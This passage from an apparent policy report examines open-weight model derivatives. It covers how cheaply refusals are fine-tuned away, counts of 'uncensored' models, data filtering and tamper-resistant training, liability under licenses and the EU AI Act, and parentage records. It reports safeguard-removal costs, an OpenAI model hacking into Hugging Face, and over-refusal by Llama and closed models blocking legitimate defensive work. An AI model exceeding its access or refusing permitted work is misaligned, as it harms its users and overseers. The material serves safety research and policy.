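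Another approach is to choose the training data more carefully. Wang and colleagues score each example by whether it would push the weights more in the danger or the safety direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also uses gradients to select examples. Even low-conflict examples weakened Llama's refusals, so selection seems more useful alongside the other methods than in place of them.

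A small publisher could use most of these methods. Alssum and colleagues had in mind a company that controls both the safety data and the fine-tuning, but anyone can download a public safety dataset and use the base model's own outputs for matching. They also found that 50 safety examples worked nearly as well as 250. With 10 percent harmful data, models trained with DER answered 3.5 percent of harmful requests when given 50 examples and 2.3 percent when given 250. The bigger obstacle is that the publisher has to know that a harmless dataset can weaken refusals and then test the finished model for both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

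## Deliberate removal of safeguards, and attempts to make them last

Some publishers remove a model's refusals on purpose and advertise the result as "uncensored." They have no reason to install a safety patch that restores them, and many people choose their models because the refusals are gone. A publisher who weakens refusals by accident would probably welcome such a patch.

The closest comparison in software is a copy of a program with an unpopular restriction removed. Xpdf, a PDF reader for Unix-like systems, obeys settings that forbid copying or printing a document. Debian's developers distributed a version patched to ignore those settings. This was a modified package rather than a hard fork, but it shows why better maintenance of the original program doesn't prevent such copies. Debian's developers could apply their patch again to each improved version of Xpdf.

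A better base model gives people who remove safeguards a better starting point. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed uncensored language models on Hugging Face and found that their growth seemed to speed up after major new releases.

Model developers can't withdraw an open-weight release either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because people have their own copies.

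### What removal costs and achieves

Removing refusals is cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the head of an AI security company said a $400 laptop can now do work that once required a senior data scientist.

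Sokhansanj tested 20 uncensored models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as crime and election disinformation. The uncensored models complied at least partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified ones. The uncensored models refused or failed to answer the rest, so the label does not guarantee compliance. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. The 20 were not a random sample, since the selection favored large and recent models from each family.

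### How common uncensored models are

Three studies counted uncensored models on Hugging Face in different ways. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how uncensored models are used in cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 language models. The AI security company 10a Labs published the most recent count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

| | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
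|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To about March 2025 | To September 9, 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| How models were identified | Machine learning, starting from a small set of known examples | Words such as "uncensored" in names, tags and model cards | Keyword searches and the output of known publishers, sorted by GPT-5 |
| Number found | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories | 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges |
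| Downloads | About 179 million | 43.1 million | Not reported |

Sokhansanj's figure is the closest to a count of openly labeled models, but the search terms included "roleplay," which probably brought in some models that still refuse requests. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to filter out irrelevant search results, which removed 30 percent of them, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The 12,182 models that remained are about 0.4 percent of all model repositories on the site.

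The download figures are further apart. The 179 million is the average in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 15,461 downloads per model, multiplied by the number of models. A few popular models can change such a total a lot. The tenth most downloaded model on that list had 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 25 million. Sokhansanj's keywords may have missed some of these, and download counts were unavailable for about a tenth of the repositories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, almost as many as all the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's data combined.

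Production of uncensored models has sped up since then. According to 10a Labs, publishers released about 89 original ones a month before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one uncensored type, up from about 600 in 2024.

Uncensored models come mostly from the same bases as other derivatives. In 10a Labs' data, 57 percent derive from Western models and 38 percent from Chinese ones. Llama makes up about half of the Western group and Qwen 80 percent of the Chinese group, so each accounts for roughly 30 percent of the total. Google's Gemma and Mistral's models account for about 10 percent each. The Chinese share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes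 the rise to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. This seems right, since Qwen's share of all new derivatives also rose steeply then.

### Copies that outlast the original

Most uncensored models reach users through intermediaries. 10a Labs' data contains 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and other people made about 1,800 copies from one publisher's 192 originals. These copies keep a model available if Hugging Face or the publisher deletes the original.

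Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, while 61 percent of the people who produced originals released only one. A website trying to limit the supply would therefore achieve more by acting against the largest copiers than against individual producers. The effect might not last, because converting a model takes little skill and others could take over. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies remain available elsewhere.

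Hugging Face's labels give users limited warning. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 16.5 percent of the uncensored models had a notice saying they were not for all audiences.

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use or recommend uncensored models, and found 1,643. It classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. These figures cover what programmers published and don't measure how many people used each program or what they asked it.

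### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model whose refusals have been removed can still use everything it learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a huge collection of text. Some developers therefore try to remove dangerous material from that text, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge if someone removes its refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used harmless questions on related subjects as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their method had three steps:

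1. A program searched every document for terms on a list. About 92 percent of the documents had too few matches to cause concern and stayed in the training data.
2. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version had a small AI model review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back those that it judged harmless.
3. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

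The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. On questions without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly fall.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, or word-pieces, of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore any of the missing knowledge. The publisher of a harmless derivative is therefore unlikely to undo this protection by accident, although that can happen with refusals.

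But a filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding "circuit breaking," which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt still defeated every defense they tried.

Filtering training data also seems to keep models from acquiring specialized knowledge but not general tendencies. Models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate than those trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any specialized knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data.

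### How well filtering holds up

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to filter training data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's.

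They also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens with their best filter as with unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many with document filtering. The second figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, so it isn't clear how large document filtering's advantage is in general.

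The most serious objection is that even the more durable safeguards cost very little to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expected data to be the main obstacle, since the public dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

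The data is less of an obstacle for specialized biology models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for models much larger than the largest one tested, which had 3 billion parameters.

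A weak filter may achieve very little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving. Removing half the documents on a subject leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence of how stricter filters would perform.

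### Training a model to resist changes

Other developers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model hard to modify. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during safety training and looks for weights that stay safe afterward. In simplified form, the aim is to find weights W that minimize

L(W) + λ max H(A(W))

L measures errors on ordinary tasks, A is a simulated modification, and H measures how harmful the modified model is. The maximum is over all the modifications the developer simulates, and λ sets how much weight to give safety. The defense can fail if an attacker chooses a modification outside that set or trains the model for longer than the simulation.

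Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred steps for unlearning methods designed to resist tampering.

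Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 attempts for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with special defenses. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, because an attacker has little use for a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities.

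Every model, including all five with special defenses, had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74. This measures the best a persistent attacker could achieve in many attempts, so a casual user might do worse. For an open-weight model, though, one success is enough, because the attacker can publish the result. The tests covered defenses that preserve refusals, so they don't show how well filtering works.

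### Attacking a model before its release

A developer can also estimate the damage in advance by modifying its own model as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

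OpenAI first trained its open-weight gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of ability on general tests. OpenAI then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model was generally weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. On one set of outside biology tests, the two were about equal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level either.

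Wallace and colleagues also found that the modified model was only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. They had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

This kind of test is more realistic than counting refusals in the original model, but it only measures the risk at the time of testing. Attackers will have better training methods and tools in a few years, and the weights will still be available. Comparing each new model with those already released could also allow a long series of models to pass, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

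### How long each protection lasts

| Protection | What defeats it | Evidence of durability |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring in a hosting service | Running a copy somewhere else | None after download |
| Learned refusals | A small amount of further training | OpenAI reduced refusals to nearly zero |
| Training against tampering | More or different training | Several hundred steps in independent tests |
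| Missing knowledge | Training on the missing material, or putting it in the prompt | Up to 10,000 steps; under $100 in computing if the data is available |

A hosting service can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but none of these protections come with downloaded weights. Developers can publish a filter alongside a model, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models without the safeguards and monitoring that commercial services normally provide. On nearly half of them, the model could also use tools, for example to run code.

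Missing knowledge is the most durable protection in the table, and the only one that attackers have to replace with something they may not have. A model that has only learned to refuse still contains everything the attacker wants. The advantage is smaller for subjects where the missing material is easy to find.

Developers have begun to use these methods in real releases, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their effectiveness against real attackers as uncertain. The results so far suggest that they make misuse hard enough to stop some casual users but very few determined ones. That can still be worthwhile. Artzi compares imperfect safeguards to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

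### Who needs a model without safeguards

Some people have good reasons to use models whose safeguards have been removed. A security researcher may need a program that attacks a test network, and ordinary models often refuse to write one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which helps them respond quickly to an attack without depending on a few closed providers. Safety researchers also need the weights to study how refusals work and fail. According to WYSU's report, police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist plot.

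Others object to the refusals themselves. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In one difficult test, Llama-3-8B refused most of those that sounded dangerous. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

The evidence of harm is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence for text models is more anecdotal. WYSU's report describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither case shows that a model let anyone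 do something they couldn't have done without it.

The risk also depends on the model's size. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The largest open-weight models are more capable, but they need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-funded groups, which would limit the number of likely attackers.

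The case for access to uncensored models is stronger for researchers than for the general public. A security team can modify a model privately, so many of the benefits don't require thousands of ready-made uncensored models on a public website. But small teams and independent researchers may rely on those models because they lack the time or skill to make their own.

Filtering could avoid part of this conflict in biology, since few users need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens and the model still works normally on other topics. It is less suitable for cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between hacking and defense as an unsolved problem for filtering, because a model that never learned how attackers break into computers would be much less useful to defenders.

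## Who is responsible for a modified model

If a derivative gives dangerous answers that its base model would have refused, people might blame the base model's developer, the person who made the derivative, or the website that distributes it. Licenses, websites and laws divide responsibility differently, and often nobody has a duty to repair the derivative.

### What the licenses pass down

The table shows what four common licenses require of someone who publishes a derivative. The Llama row describes Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, and the Gemma row describes Google's terms for Gemma 3.

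| License | What the publisher must do | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice and license text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the license, keep existing notices and mark changed files | None |
| Llama | Include Meta's agreement and notice, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" | Meta's acceptable use policy; very large companies need a separate license |
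| Gemma | Include Google's terms and notice, mark changed files and bind recipients to the same limits | Google's prohibited use policy |

None of these four licenses requires a publisher to test or repair a derivative, and all of them disclaim warranties. Meta's acceptable use policy comes closest to imposing a safety duty, because it forbids people to hide known dangers of their AI systems from users. But it doesn't cover dangers that a publisher misses by not retesting a fine-tune.

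License terms can also differ within a model family. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive license than K2. Alibaba put the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

Normally only the licensor can enforce a license, so someone harmed by a Llama derivative can't sue its publisher for breaking Meta's use policy. They may have a claim under other laws. Software developers have enforced open-source licenses through copyright law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a person who ignores the conditions of an open-source license may be infringing copyright.

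Model developers are in a weaker position because, as RedMonk points out, it's legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights. If copyright doesn't cover them, Meta and Google would have to rely on contracts, which generally bind only people who accepted the terms. Publishers often relabel Gemma derivatives as Apache 2.0, so someone further down the lineage may never have seen Google's terms. No court appears to have enforced any of these licenses against the publisher of a derivative model.

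Hosting sites have more practical power, since Hugging Face can delete a repository without going to court. But deletion doesn't affect copies people already have, and European regulators hold the uploader responsible for a model, not the host.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. As a rough guide, these are models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This applies even if they are outside the EU or give the model away as part of a commercial activity.

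Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

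Cooley notes that amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, until December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI safety components in regulated products until August 2, 2028. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) don't alter the rules for people who modify general-purpose models.

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines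 aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

- Training the original: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
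- One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴
- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰

The fine-tune is 5,000 times too small to make its publisher a provider, since reaching the threshold would take 5 trillion tokens. Many fine-tunes are far smaller. A dataset of 5,000 examples with 400 tokens each has only 2 million tokens, and the threshold is 2.5 million times that.

The Commission's draft guidelines were much stricter. They set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran, and fine-tuning this model on about 7 billion tokens would have reached it.

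If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, a fallback threshold applies. For a model of this size, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 79 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The ordinary threshold is 63 times higher, so a modifier could become a provider simply because the base model's developer disclosed too little.

Someone who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and its new training data. The Commission wants to let most developers build on existing models without much paperwork. It expects few modifications to cross the threshold now, but more to do so as people use more computing power for them.

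### The open-source exemption

Some providers of open models don't have to supply technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't need a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, providers must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a license that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it.

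A model doesn't qualify just because the public can download it. The guidelines give limits based on the number of users as an example of terms that disqualify a license, so Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users would presumably disqualify its license. Restrictions aimed at serious safety risks can be acceptable if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

Nobel and colleagues object that the AI Act rewards developers for publishing weights without requiring openness about datasets. This is partly right, but exempt providers still have to publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. The summary helps outsiders check what kinds of material went into a model, but it isn't enough to let them rebuild or repair the model.

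The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk," a category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add smaller models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if the weights are public.

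### What the threshold leaves uncovered

The model in the example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the law doesn't presume it has systemic risk. If its developer releases it under Apache 2.0, someone could fine-tune it on harmless data that happens to destroy its refusals. The developer would have had no duty under the systemic-risk rules to test for this, and the person who fine-tuned it wouldn't be a provider. Unless the Commission designates the model, nobody would have a duty under the general-purpose rules to notice the problem.

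The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much new ability the change adds, but a poor guide to how much safety it removes. In the experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, training all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights on 100 harmless examples was enough to make it answer most harmful requests. Quantizing a model or averaging two models takes almost no computing, so a publisher could make dozens of derivatives this way without approaching the threshold.

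The guidelines could be read more strictly, because the general test includes a significant change in systemic risk and the one-third figure is only an indicator. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model makes someone its provider. However, its FAQ says developers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they exceed one third, so that argument would probably face a challenge.

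For models with systemic risk, most of the responsibility seems to stay with the original developer. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that this developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of small ones. For example, OpenAI tested a deliberately modified version of gpt-oss before releasing the model. It makes sense to give this duty to the company with the most money and expertise, although it can't recall the weights if its assessment is wrong.

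The 2026 amendments added a ban that applies regardless of how much computing a modification used. It covers AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such content, and providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown. An app built on a modified image generator would be covered, but it is less clear whether a file of weights alone counts as an "AI system".

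### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, has a different test for modified products. A person who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a software update counts if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects whether it meets the law's requirements. A programmer who deletes one line that checks passwords could therefore become a manufacturer. A similar test for models would check whether refusals still worked after fine-tuning.

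Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must provide more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The other main duties start on December 11, 2027. The law's text on EUR-Lex shows that several of them address problems that also occur in software forks.

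| Manufacturer's duty | Related problem in software forks |
|---|---|
| Handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | Maintainers abandon forks that people still use |
| State the month and year when support ends | Users can't tell when a maintainer has stopped work |
| Provide a single point of contact | Two of the TARmageddon libraries listed no security contact |
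| Report flaws in a component to its maintainer, and share any fix | Ultimaker's repair took two years to appear in Marlin |

The duty to share fixes could help most, because code goes from forks back to their originals only about half as often as it goes the other way. But Huehn's *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches* explains that the original's maintainers don't have to accept a fix. If the original project is gone or inactive, many lawyers favor just publishing a repaired fork, according to Huehn's *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*. This meets the immediate need but could create more forks that nobody maintains.

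The law is much less strict about free software. People who only contribute code aren't responsible for a project, and the law doesn't apply to a person who publishes free software without making money from it, even if they include a donation link. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an organization that supports free software for commercial use can be an "open-source steward," which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities but doesn't pay administrative fines. The Apache Software Foundation would probably be a steward for OpenOffice, so the law gives OpenOffice's users no firm protection against another 901-day wait for a fix.

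It's uncertain how much of this applies to models. The law defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, according to BCLP, whereas weights are numbers that code uses. Garberding (2026) treats AI systems as products under the Cyber Resilience Act and says both laws apply to them. That seems right for a program sold with a model inside it, but the status of weights on their own is still unclear. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the two laws interact.

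Even if weights count, the free-software rules would probably exempt most hobbyists who upload derivatives. The rules would matter more for companies that sell products built on those derivatives. They would have to handle security flaws in the whole product, including parts they didn't make, although it isn't clear that weak refusals would count as a security flaw.

The law also lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software, if users of older versions can switch for free and don't have to pay to adapt their systems. Switching to a new version of an ordinary program may mean installing an update. A company with 2,000 adapters for an old model might have to retrain them all, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to argue that switching is free.

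### The American dispute over Chinese models

Governments can also restrict who may use a model, regardless of its license. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. RedMonk reports that a trade association of startups objected within two days. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then posted the industry's open letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed a day later, but Anthropic was not among the signatories RedMonk names.

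Supporters of restrictions say that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. RedMonk calls these accusations unsubstantiated. Artzi describes another argument for restrictions, that a small, stable group of large companies is easier for regulators to certify and gives victims somebody to hold liable. When an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI. It would have had much less recourse against the anonymous publisher of a derivative model.

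Opponents can cite the same incident. Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its defense, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Many American businesses also rely on Chinese models. One report cited by RedMonk puts Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter at 63 percent, up from 4.5 percent in early 2025.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Artzi notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. RedMonk's clients include Google, IBM and Microsoft, which all signed the letter, and Artzi works for Google DeepMind. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own statements, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

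A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Many large American open models derive from Chinese ones, and many publishers don't name the parent model. If the ban covered derivatives, officials would need reliable records of which model each one came from. If it didn't, a company could avoid the ban by using a lightly modified copy. Neither version would address the safety of American models that someone had modified to remove refusals.

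Many lineages also depend on decisions made in China. According to RedMonk, the Chinese government helps subsidize companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, partly through an $8 billion investment fund. It isn't clear how far that support will extend as costs rise, and Artzi cautions that outsiders probably can't work out how much these companies rely on it. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, so fewer open releases from the company could affect developers far outside China.

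### Proposals borrowed from software

If each widely used derivative had a named maintainer, people would know whom to contact about a flaw. Finding that contact was the main difficulty with TARmageddon. Naming a maintainer would not provide the data or computing power needed to repair the weights. Requiring every uploader to name one would produce many useless contact addresses. A better rule would start with the 1.5 percent of Hugging Face repositories that receive nearly all downloads.

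With an end-of-support date, users would know when to stop expecting repairs, as they do with Ubuntu releases. Five years of support, the usual minimum in the Cyber Resilience Act, seems unrealistic for a model that people lose interest in after six weeks. It would also be hard to pay for. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20 percent of usage but only 4 percent of revenue. A statement that a model will get no updates would still be useful, because companies could then avoid building important products on it.

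A public advisory list would help publishers learn about flaws that are now reported in blog posts and forum threads. It would work best for flaws in templates and tokenizers, where an advisory could point to the corrected file. For a flaw in the weights, an advisory could only list the derivatives to test. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. But a report to a regulator warns other users only if someone publishes it.

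An advisory list also needs to know which models descend from the flawed one. Signed parentage records could supply this information:

1. The publisher runs the model's files through a program that computes a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing even one weight gives a different hash.
2. The publisher writes a record with the hashes of the new model and its parents, and the method used, such as fine-tuning or quantization.
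3. The publisher signs the record with a private digital key.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the files have changed since.

Formats for such records already exist. Garberding lists two, CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, which extend the software "bill of materials," a list of a program's components, to AI models. If the records were complete, a search for a flawed model's derivatives would also find those that no longer have the base model's name.

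However, a publisher could sign a record that names the wrong parent, because a signature proves only who made the statement. For a quantized copy, an inspector can't always check the record by quantizing the named parent again and comparing hashes, because different programs produce different files from the same weights. Comparing the copy's weights with those of related models, as Li and colleagues did, would be a better check. Parentage records also don't show whether a derivative is safe, though they do show where to look for inherited flaws.

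Foundation stewardship addresses a different risk, that a company will close a project or change its license. The Linux Foundation has been a neutral host for forks such as Valkey and is now trying to standardize model licenses. In August 2026 it asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a license written for models as well as their code and data. RedMonk reports that the license already covers 19 Nvidia models, but that disputes over its definitions could still prevent approval.

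A foundation could keep a model's files online, coordinate advisories and give regulators an organization to contact. It couldn't build a successor without training data, or pay for large training runs unless its members funded them. A foundation is therefore most promising for projects such as Olmo that publish their data and training recipes.
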